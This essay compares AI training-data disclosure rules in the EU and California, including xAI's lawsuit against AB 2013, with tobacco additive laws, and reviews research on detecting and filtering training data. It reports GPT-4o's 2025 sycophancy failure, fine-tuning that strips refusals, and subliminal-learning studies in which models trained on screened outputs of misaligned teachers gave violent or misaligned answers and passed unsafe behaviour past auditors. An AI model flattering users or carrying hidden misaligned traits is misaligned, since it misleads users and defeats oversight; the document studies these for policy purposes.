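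The duty to delete makes it harder to follow a developer over time. Massachusetts had kept years of filings, and without them researchers could not have shown that the nicotine yield of American cigarettes had risen. An office that requests one document for one purpose and then deletes it will not build up such a series. It would have to ask developers for old versions of the document, which signatories of the code must keep for ten years.

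### When a company modifies someone else's model

Most companies that fine-tune a model did not build it. A bank, for example, may train an existing model on its own correspondence. If the original developer does the fine-tuning, the Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer must update its documentation. Another company has to report only if it changes the model so much that it counts as a provider itself.

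The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before the obligations began. Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model becomes a provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator for this is normally whether the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission expects this to happen "only in exceptional circumstances".

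Suppose a bank takes a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 7 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the original training took 6 × 70 billion × 7 trillion, or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The reporting threshold is a third of that, or 9.8 × 10²³. The bank trains the model on 10 billion tokens of its own documents, three times over, which takes 6 × 70 billion × 30 billion, or about 1.3 × 10²² operations. That is 0.4% of the original, so the bank reports nothing. To reach the threshold, it would have to process more than 2.3 trillion tokens.

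If the bank cannot find out or estimate how much computing the developer used, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose. That is 3.3 × 10²² operations, about a thirtieth of the earlier threshold. The bank would still be below it, but a run of 80 billion tokens would not. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations.

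Companies may need the fallback often, because the form does not tell them how much computing the original developer used. Developers report that figure to the authorities but not to the companies that build on their models, and few publish it. A company can therefore have to report because the original developer kept the figure secret.

A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and summarise only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the safety duties for that class.

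The high threshold has a good practical justification, since so many firms fine-tune models that the AI Office could not read a file from each. But computing is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training. In cigarettes, too, an additive's weight is a poor guide to its effect, and American law counts a cigarette as new if its maker changes a single additive. A company that strips out a model's safety training would normally have nothing to report under Article 53, unless the Commission departed from its own indicator.

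### What developers publish voluntarily

Developers publish some fine-tuning information that no law requires, mainly in system cards and behaviour specifications. A system card accompanies a new model and mostly reports safety tests. A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, describes how a model should act.

System cards contain little about training. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists the kinds of data in one sentence: public web pages, material from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI (2025) says it trains o3 and its other reasoning models with "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". Reinforcement learning means rewarding a model for good outputs, and a chain of thought is the reasoning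 it writes out before it answers. The phrase does not specify what counted as a good output.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using each company's flagship model from around the first half of 2025. The average score was 41. Companies earned 67% of the points for their policies on model behaviour, but only 31% for how they acquired their data and 15% for basic properties of the data, such as size and languages. Anthropic earned 100% on behaviour policies and 25% on data acquisition, OpenAI earned 75% and 8%, and xAI earned 75% and 0%.

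The leading companies are much more willing to describe the behaviour they want than the training they use to get it. A behaviour specification is probably more useful to an ordinary user than a training recipe, because anyone can compare the model's behaviour with it. But it describes only the intended behaviour, so when a model departs from it, outsiders cannot tell which part of the training went wrong.

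The average had been 58 in 2024. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index, since 55 indicators were new and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies also disclosed less. Meta had earlier disclosed its instructions for creating data and the stages and objectives of its training, but it disclosed none of these for Llama 4.

Some companies also scored higher because they put more effort into their reports. The researchers compiled the reports for six companies, including Anthropic, and these scored about half as much on average as the reports that companies wrote themselves. That does not explain OpenAI's score, since OpenAI wrote its own report.

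IBM scored 95, including every point for data and computing, so a company can answer such questions if it wants to. But IBM may have less to lose by answering them. It put the total cost of its Granite model at about $10 million, and it sells to businesses, which have more use for this information than consumers do. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses.

Releasing a model's weights is no guarantee either. Alibaba and DeepSeek both did so, and each got 17% on acquiring data.

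### Raters, rewards and model-written examples

People who compare a model's answers follow written guidelines, which might call for a cautious reply to a medical question or a short reply to a simple one. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, one of the company reports behind the index, gave Anthropic no point for disclosing these guidelines. Anthropic had described its instructions to raters in earlier research, but the Stanford researchers could not tell whether it still used them. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* lists OpenAI's guidelines as "Not disclosed".

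Like the public summary, the EU's confidential form does not require developers to disclose their annotation guidelines. Developers must describe the "methods and resources used to annotate data" in a 300-word answer that also covers how they collected data, generated synthetic data and obtained rights from third parties. They can answer in full without quoting any of the guidelines.

The form is vaguest about the design of the reward, which matters even more. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users excessively. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. If the form had been in use, the entry on what the model was designed to optimise for could have read "human preferences" both before and after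 the change. The public learned the cause because the failure was obvious and OpenAI chose to explain it.

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning examples written by other models. Anthropic withheld the sources and purpose of its synthetic data, calling them "proprietary". In the EU's confidential form, developers must also describe how they generated the data, which the public summary does not require. They do not have to supply the examples or the written rules that the generating model followed.

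Companies have a better case for keeping these three things from the public than for hiding which websites they crawled, because rivals cannot easily guess how a developer balances helpfulness against caution. This supports confidential reporting, which Article 78 already provides for. Copyright is the main legal risk in describing web data, but it is much less of an obstacle here because a developer usually controls its rater guidelines and synthetic examples. It could give the AI Office a few thousand of the examples without exposing itself to a publisher's lawsuit.

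The Act lets the Office request any further information it needs to assess whether a developer complies, so it could ask for the guidelines, the reward rules and a sample of examples without waiting for a better form. Its reported requests so far have concerned security, incidents, monitoring and copyright.

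## California's training data law and the xAI lawsuit

California's training data law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), relies entirely on what developers post on their own websites, with no equivalent of the AI Act's confidential file. Since 1 January 2026 it has applied to companies that offer Californians generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Three days before it took effect, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued to block it. xAI argued that publication would destroy its trade secrets without compensation, the same objection that had defeated Massachusetts's tobacco ingredient law, and added claims about free speech and vagueness. In March a federal judge let the law stand while the case continues, partly because xAI had not told him what its secrets were.

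### Twelve topics and no form

The governor signed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) on 28 September 2024. A developer must post a summary of its training data before it first offers a system to Californians, free or paid, and again before each substantial modification. The newsletter Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including the first version of ChatGPT.

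The summary must cover twelve topics:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range is enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
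8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected the data, and whether it is still collecting
11. when it first used them
12. whether it used synthetic data

A developer can answer five of the twelve items with little more than a yes or no. These cover intellectual property, licensing, personal information, consumer information and synthetic data. The EU has a form with fixed fields, but California lets each developer choose the format and level of detail. Shen and colleagues point out that California's privacy disclosures also lacked a standard format, and that critics called them "functionally useless".

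The bill lost much of its detail in the legislature. Opponents complained of loose definitions and weak protection for trade secrets, and legislators responded by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary". They later narrowed the bill to generative AI, added exemptions and allowed general ranges for the number of data points. California thus dealt with trade secrets by requiring less disclosure, rather than by letting companies mark their answers as confidential, as European tobacco law does, or by collecting fuller answers in private.

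AB 2013 covers many more companies that fine-tune models than the AI Act does. It defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, and it counts anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use as a developer. A bank that trains an existing model on its own documents would normally have nothing to report in Europe, because it uses too little computing power. In California it would have to post a summary if it offered the result to its customers and the fine-tuning had materially changed how the model worked. Shen and colleagues describe a late amendment as limiting the duty to the original developer, but the final definition still includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. The twelve topics a summary must cover concern only data, so a developer can address them all without publishing the instructions it gave its raters or the behaviour it rewarded.

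The law exempts systems used only to ensure security and integrity, systems used only to operate aircraft in the national airspace, and defence or national security systems available only to a federal body. It does not exempt small companies or open models, so in principle a student who releases an image generator has the same duty as Google.

### Enforcement without an agency

The legislature named no agency to enforce AB 2013 and set no penalty. A committee analysis pointed instead to California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices, and the state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement. Shen and colleagues write that the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that statute. The total would depend on how a court counted violations, but for a company such as Google it would probably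 be tiny compared with the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover. Shen and colleagues also doubt that the state has enough staff who understand AI.

Private parties can sue under the same statute, but they can win only an order to comply or the return of money they lost, not penalties. They must also show that the missing disclosure itself cost them money. A novelist whose book is in the data would have to prove that she lost money because the developer didn't disclose the book, not because it used the book, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

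### What the developers posted

OpenAI posted a short document about its systems as a whole, which lists "publicly available data", data from partners, information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", and synthetic data. The company had named almost the same sources for GPT-5 when the EU's duty began. Popular AI reports that OpenAI dates its collection from around 2018. That answers the question about timing, but a period of eight years doesn't show when any particular data was collected.

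Google's statement is about as brief and covers generative AI in Ads, Pixel phones, Search, YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. Google is franker on one point, conceding that datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" and that some contain personal or aggregate consumer information. It does not link any of this to a particular product, so readers cannot tell whether the personal information went into Search, Gemini or both.

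Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three. In it, Anthropic tries to address every required topic and gives some information on how it acquired and processed its data. But they concluded that none of the three was specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to give anyone grounds to demand a change in training. They wrote within weeks of the law taking effect, but the summaries from OpenAI and xAI were still broad at the end of November, when Popular AI described them. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings might learn of a source to check and the dates of collection.

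xAI posted its own summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, inside a document called its Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. The summary names broad groups such as public internet data and material from third parties. In court the company called it a "high-level, limited disclosure" that it had made as a precaution.

A single company-wide statement also defeats the rule on retraining. The law requires a new posting when a developer substantially changes a system, but if the statement already covers every kind of data the company might use, the developer can retrain on different material without changing the text. The pooled tobacco lists hid changes to individual brands in the same way.

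### The secrets xAI did not identify

Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint of 29 December, in which the company called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In January xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it until the case ended. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win. Judge Jesus Bernal heard the argument on 23 February and refused the request on 4 March, without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

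xAI's main filing, *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. xAI argues that developers compete by finding data their rivals lack, so a rival that learned the sources would acquire the same data. It also argues that the sizes would help rivals spot gaps in their own collections, and that the cleaning methods would show them which data xAI thought worth keeping. To show that it protects this information, xAI describes confidentiality agreements, secure storage, simulated security breaches, and access that depends on an employee's role and expires when a project ends.

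xAI's filing describes its security measures in much more detail than its secrets. Its main example concerns legal data. xAI suggested that many developers might use court websites, while some might turn to less obvious sources such as Justia, a free legal site, or the Government Publishing Office. It did not say that it had used either of these, or that any particular fact about Grok's data would be worth money to a competitor.

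Bernal accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But *Trade Secrets 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), reports that he found xAI's "generalized, abstract pleading" too thin to support a ruling in its favour. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his remark about the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". California's lawyers also argue on appeal that xAI has not named one secret it would have to publish, and that the law calls only for high-level descriptions.

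A company cannot describe a secret in a public complaint without giving it away. But courts often let a party file sensitive details under seal, where only the judge and the opposing lawyers can read them. xAI itself cited an order protecting training data in a suit by authors against OpenAI as proof that such data are trade secrets. That order is weak support for xAI's claim because it concerned the datasets themselves, which the authors' side could inspect under restrictions, while AB 2013 requires a summary.

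The summary that xAI posted weakens the claim further, because the company told the court that the summary revealed no trade secrets. If the summary also satisfies the law, the law has taken nothing. xAI's case therefore depends on the state demanding more. Weld (2026), in *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law*, reported that in early March the company was still complaining that California had not properly disclosed whether it planned any enforcement. By August xAI had also published a summary for Grok under the EU's rules, and its contents are no longer secret in California either.

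### The tobacco ruling in the xAI case

If xAI can identify a secret, it has two arguments that forced publication would be a taking. The main one resembles Judge Selya's position in the Massachusetts case, that forced publication of a trade secret is automatically a taking. xAI has stronger precedent for this than Selya had, because in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) the Supreme Court held, without weighing the public benefit, that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. xAI's fallback argument relies on the three-part test that Torruella applied, though the company reserved the right to ask the Supreme Court to abolish that test.

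xAI cited the tobacco ruling twice under the fallback. It borrowed Torruella's description of the economic loss as "potentially tremendous", and his view that a state must show "more than a possible beneficial effect" before it destroys a valuable secret. It cited both passages as the decision of the full court, although neither of his colleagues joined all of his reasoning. The company cited the case again in the Supreme Court in March, in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which backs drug makers in a dispute over an Oregon law. It is unclear whether California's lawyers or Bernal discussed the tobacco ruling. Nathan and colleagues do not mention it in their account of his order, and he had little need of it once he had found that xAI had not identified a secret.

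The cigarette makers had a much stronger trade secret claim than xAI does, since Massachusetts wanted a ranked list of ingredients for each brand and conceded that the complete lists were trade secrets. California asks developers for the sources of their training data, its size in general ranges, and their reasons for using it, but not the proportions. Knowing that Grok was trained on public web pages and third-party data does not help a competitor build it.

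The first of the twelve topics, the "sources or owners" of the data, is the most likely to expose something valuable. Naming them could mean writing "public web pages", or it could mean listing every firm that ever sold data to xAI, which would let a rival approach the same sellers. According to Popular AI, xAI argued in its reply brief on appeal that even a partial account of its sources could tip off competitors. This is plausible for licensed and specially made datasets, but much less so for the public web, which every large developer crawls.

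California's law is harsher in one respect than the one the First Circuit struck down. Massachusetts would have kept ingredient lists confidential until it could justify publishing them, and a company could have sued before publication. California requires developers to publish their answers directly, with no way to mark any as secret, and the state doesn't have to show that disclosing a particular fact would benefit anyone. Torruella thought even the Massachusetts standard was too low, so he would presumably have objected more strongly to a law with none. California's law protects trade secrets only through the words "high-level", and that protection works only if courts read them generously.

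The cases were also at different stages. The 2002 tobacco decision reviewed a permanent order after years of litigation, while Bernal made a preliminary ruling nine weeks after xAI's complaint. That difference doesn't fully explain why xAI lost, because the cigarette makers had also won at the preliminary stage.

xAI also stresses that when it began work in early 2023, before the bill was introduced, nothing had warned it to expect such a duty. That is a fair complaint about Grok-1, and about the law's reach back to 2022 generally, but a weaker one about Grok-3 and Grok-4, which xAI released in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill. *Monsanto* counts against companies that knew the terms in advance, though Torruella refused to apply it to firms that had to disclose merely to stay in the market.

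California could also argue that the remedy for a taking is compensation, not an injunction, a point Massachusetts neglected to raise on appeal. xAI replies that California provides no way to pay that compensation.

The appeal is before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which has been less sympathetic to such claims than the First Circuit was. In 2025 it upheld Oregon's drug law by two votes to one. According to PYMNTS, a financial news site, the law requires companies to report revenue and pricing for drugs that cost more than $100 a month or have risen steeply in price. By xAI's account, the court held that drug makers cannot reasonably expect to keep such secrets because they work in a "highly regulated" industry. That reasoning does not apply easily to AI, which was hardly regulated when xAI started. Oregon must also decide that disclosure is in the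 public interest before it publishes a trade secret, a step that California's law does not include.

### Compelled speech

Bernal took the free-speech claim more seriously, finding a "distinct possibility", though not a likelihood, that xAI would win on it. The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, and the Supreme Court has extended that right to companies and to plain statements of fact. The Massachusetts case was decided on property rights, so it gives no guidance on this claim.

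The outcome depends largely on which test a court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show a compelling interest and a law that fits it closely, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for restrictions on commercial speech, requires a substantial interest and a reasonable fit. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. This test allows a state to require the disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information.

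xAI argued for strict scrutiny because the law dictates what a developer must talk about. It added that California discriminates between viewpoints, since the state exempts security and defence systems, and since legislators hoped that the summaries would help to expose bias in training data. The best precedent for xAI is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a suit by Musk's social media company, in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law on reporting content-moderation policies. But that law made companies explain how they treated contested categories such as hate speech, and the size of a dataset is not a matter of opinion.

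California answers that the law requires facts about a product on sale, so that buyers can compare systems and judge where their limitations might come from. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the state's brief, which calls such disclosure "classic commercial speech". Bernal agreed that the summaries were probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit had used the same test in the Oregon case, reasoning that the drug reports gave economic information about products on the market.

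xAI has attacked that reasoning in both courts. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI argues that commercial speech means speech that proposes a sale, and that a company which is saying nothing cannot be engaged in it. If a state can require any fact that buyers might like to know, it could make Hermès explain who gets to buy its handbags. The company accepts that health and safety warnings may belong under a more lenient rule because of their long history. That would cover the warning on a cigarette packet, but a training data summary has no such history.

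The state has a harder time showing what buyers gain. xAI argues that consumers care how a model performs, and that its published test results are more useful to them than a description of datasets. It also asks why the law covers old models that hardly anyone still uses. In its appeal, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says Bernal accepted that "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient interest, then ruled against the company on speculation that California might prove something better later.

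xAI is probably right about most individual users. Few people will choose a chatbot by reading a paragraph like OpenAI's, and Shen and colleagues, who favour transparency, agree that the law does not make clear how the information would help consumers. The legislators had other readers in mind as well. The California Labor Federation supported the bill because employers might use AI to judge workers, and an employer's lawyer could make some use of an honest answer on personal data. But the summaries are of little value largely because the legislature weakened them to meet the industry's objections, and xAI now uses their lack of value as a reason to strike the law down.

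### How much detail is enough

xAI's third claim is that the law is too vague to obey. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and a developer cannot tell, the company wrote, whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages". PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets* gives an example from the complaint, which asks whether a developer may simply name "the Internet" as a source or must list the Library of Congress and the websites of the courts. The law also refers in one place to data used to train a system and in another to data used in its development, which could be a far larger set. And because the twelve topics are a minimum, a developer that covers all of them might still fall short.

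Bernal held that the record was not yet developed enough to decide this claim. The complaint about length has some force, because Google and Anthropic produced documents of very different detail in response to the same sentence in the law. California in effect answers both the vagueness claim and the trade-secret claim by insisting that it wants only high-level descriptions. This answer helps California in court, but the more firmly the state says that a short general account is enough, the harder it will be to penalise OpenAI for writing one.

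xAI's own claims also pull against each other. To show a taking, it has to argue that the law demands valuable detail, but the vagueness claim rests on the idea that nobody can tell how much the law demands.

xAI warned that disclosure might lead a nervous developer to drop datasets that California could consider too biased. The company sees this as a harm to free speech, but some legislators wanted the law to reduce bias and would have welcomed it. As in the EU, no developer appears to have announced such a change to its products.

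### The appeal

On 18 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal against Bernal's refusal. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a worry xAI had raised with its handbag example. Popular AI reported that the court had published no decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused the rest of the case until the Ninth Circuit rules, and developers must comply with the law in the meantime. The ruling will settle only whether xAI gets temporary protection, though the judges will probably have to say which free-speech test applies.

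That choice could matter more than the fate of AB 2013. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that xAI's narrow reading of *Zauderer* would call into question California and New York laws requiring AI developers to disclose safety information, as well as financial and environmental disclosure rules. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, sides with the state in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

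The Supreme Court may intervene first. In the Oregon case, PhRMA (2026), the drug makers' trade association, asked it to decide whether a state may require firms to disclose product information merely to correct an imbalance between buyers and sellers. PhRMA also asked whether firms in highly regulated industries have any protected expectation of secrecy. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reported in June that the justices had asked the federal government whether they should take the case.

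The Ninth Circuit could uphold part of AB 2013 and block the rest. In November it split another California disclosure law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies must report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but for now the state cannot make them report indirect emissions or their financial risk from climate change. The judges could similarly divide AB 2013's twelve topics, keeping those that call for a date, a range or a yes or no, and suspending the open-ended ones, such as how each dataset serves the system's purpose. That would remove much of xAI's complaint about vagueness, but it would leave Californians with even less information than OpenAI's few sentences provide.

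## Where the comparison between additives and training data holds and where it fails

Cigarette makers and AI developers know what went into their products, but nobody can work out the full recipe from the product alone. Both call the recipe a trade secret and prefer to describe it in general terms. Cigarette makers listed 599 additives without amounts, and AI developers cite "publicly available data" without naming sources. These similarities make the tobacco record worth studying, but the ingredients differ in number and ownership. Additives are several hundred known chemicals that nobody owns, while training data is trillions of pieces of text, much of which has an owner.

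### Testing a finished model

A laboratory can detect menthol in a cigarette without the maker's help, although no test recovers the whole ingredient list. For an AI model, even a test for a single document is unreliable. The usual method, a membership test, measures the probability the model assigns to each word of the document, since training on a text raises those probabilities. But clichés and boilerplate get high probabilities even if the model never saw that particular text, so testers compare the model with a reference model that did not train on it.

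*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this method can detect under nearly ideal conditions. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published its training data and the order in which the model saw them. They reran a 50-billion-token stage of its training and swapped in new documents at about 0.2% of the positions. The documents came in 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair the model trained on. The researchers compared this run with the institute's original, which was identical except for the swaps.

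Training on a document once did have a measurable effect. In 85% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the one in the training data gained more probability than its partner. But the effect was too small to identify individual documents reliably. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents, the test detected 3.8% of the used ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. If a writers' union tested 100,000 documents, of which a developer had used 200, the test would correctly flag about eight at the 3.8% rate and wrongly flag about 998.

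A real outsider would do worse, because nobody outside the company has such a reference model, and without one the tests did little better than guessing. The institute also trained a reference on the same data in a different order, and it worked nearly as well as the ideal one. But building it requires the developer's exact data, which is what the outsider is trying to discover.

Repetition makes detection much easier. The test detected 79% of scientific papers that the model had been trained on eight times, though that figure rests on only about 100 pairs. A much-copied bestseller should therefore be easier to detect than an obscure novelist's only book. With a separate cut-off for each source, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but 5.5% of scientific papers.

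Training on a whole collection is easier still to detect. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on a collection when they had the ideal reference, and 87 pairs when their only reference was an earlier published version of the model. A newspaper publisher could supply thousands of articles, but it would also need similar articles that the developer had certainly not used.

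The comparison articles matter because a model also learns from similar documents. Scientific papers that the researchers had left out of training also became more probable under the model, and this shift was nearly twice as large as the extra gain from including a paper. A publisher without good comparison articles could easily mistake that shift for proof that the model was trained on its work. Many earlier tests had a related flaw. They compared older documents that the model had seen with newer ones that it had not, and a simple classifier could tell the two groups apart without using the model.

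*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that controls for such differences, covers every stage of training and finds curated maths data much easier to detect than any other type. Specially prepared data may therefore be easier to check than the web text that makes up most of a training set. But all this evidence comes from open models, and a company that sells access to a closed model need not reveal the word probabilities the tests use.

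A model reciting a text does not prove that the text was in its training data either. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages word for word even though the passages were not in their training data.

### Proof with the developer's help

Some proposals would have publishers mark their articles before models are trained on them. A publisher can plant a canary, a unique string of text, and later check whether a model has learned it. It can also add a watermark, a faint statistical pattern that carries over into the output of models trained on the text. Shen and colleagues consider these methods more reliable than membership tests, provided the marks survive data cleaning and further training. Neither method helps a writer whose books went online unmarked.

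Cryptography offers a different kind of check. Before training, the developer computes a hash of its dataset, a short code that changes if anything in the data changes, and gives the hash to a regulator. It later supplies a mathematical proof that every training step used only data matching that hash. Alternatively, the developer could train the model inside secure hardware that certifies which data and code it loaded.

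Shen and colleagues say the main weakness is that hashes match only exact copies, so a trivially altered copy of a book has a different hash. The amount of computing required is also a problem, and they list faster methods as a research need. Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer used the data it committed to. Someone would still have to open the dataset to find out whether it contained pirated books or a country's medical records.

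Officials could inspect training data, which is the best reply to the objection that nobody can check it. Tobacco regulators also depend on records to detect added sugar and ammonia, and courts have let authors' lawyers examine training data under restrictions. An official with the same access would not need a membership test, though a text search would still miss paraphrases and translations.

Inspecting training data also requires that someone has kept them, whereas a tobacco inspector can buy another pack. Matulionyte points out in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* that developers may delete data after training, and that some never hold the data because they train models on data that stay with other organisations.

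### A list of hazardous data

FDA has a list of 111 harmful constituents, which are identifiable substances such as cadmium. The closest equivalent for training data is the list of codes that child-protection organisations keep for known images of abuse, which developers can match against their files. Beyond such illegal material, the hazard is usually a subject rather than a specific item, which makes a list much harder to write.

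Dangerous biology is the best-studied case. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing a subject from the training data would keep a model from learning it. Their first filter flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of suspect terms. In one version, a small classifier then tried to separate dangerous text from ordinary biology among the flagged documents. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pre-training documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data.

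Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the dangerous subjects without lowering their scores on general tests. The knowledge was also hard to restore, even when the researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training often fail within a few hundred steps. This durability matters most for models whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

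For data regulation, the experiment is something like a toxicology result, because removing an ingredient measurably changed the product. But the researchers measured dangerous ability only indirectly, with a multiple-choice test of harmless questions. And the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool.

Other results are more mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a filter that was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable model. It also raises the problem that some knowledge, as in computer security, serves both attack and defence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A rule against pathogen data might therefore work even if one against flattery or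 deceit did not.

Deciding which parts of a document to remove is also difficult. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents can remove too much good material. Brazil's ban on nearly all additives was similarly broad, though it harms a cigarette less than losing a twelfth of its training data would harm a model.

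A flawed ingredient does not always make a flawed product. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer can give under-represented groups more weight during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A hazard list for data could reasonably cover illegal images and a few kinds of dangerous science. For bias, dishonesty and most other complaints about chatbots, regulators would learn more by testing the model, much as Massachusetts measured nicotine in smoke without asking what the makers had added.

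### Harmless-looking data

Burning makes some tobacco additives more dangerous than they are in food. Similarly, training can produce effects that are not apparent from the data. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, and the student can pick up traits of the teacher that do not appear in the text.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which earlier research had shown can make a model hostile on unrelated subjects. They then had the fine-tuned model continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list, and any list containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

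The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10% of the time, and some of those answers called for crime and violence. Students of harmless teachers gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The rate was about 8% when the teacher wrote out correct solutions to school maths problems instead. The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same starting model or closely matched ones. The researchers also proved that, under that condition, a small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher.

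Someone inspecting the numbers would probably find nothing. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher model's numbers from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. In the same project, the student of a Trump-loving teacher model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers on politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. But the effect varied greatly between models, and one of the three they tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost none.

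The strongest counter-evidence comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA is a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments with open models, subliminal learning disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the original instructions and in 13% without them, against a baseline of 9%.

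These results make the effect look fragile, but they are not grounds for dismissing the misalignment that Cloud and colleagues found, because that experiment used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not publish its procedure. Many companies that adapt someone else's model also use LoRA because it is cheap, and European law rarely requires them to report anything about their fine-tuning.

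Other researchers have looked at settings closer to commercial use. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studies agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. A filter removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teachers' records, but unsafe behaviour still reached some of the students. The researchers could not find what carried it. The selection itself may have done so, because the filter left some tasks better represented than others. If so, an auditor could approve every remaining record and miss a pattern in the whole set. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly as each model trained the next.

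The useful fact to disclose here is where the data came from. A regulator would learn nothing from reading ten thousand lists of numbers, but naming the model that generated them could prompt the right questions. Developers must name that model in the EU's public summary only if it is on the market, and the riskier model may be an unreleased version with a fault its developer has not noticed.

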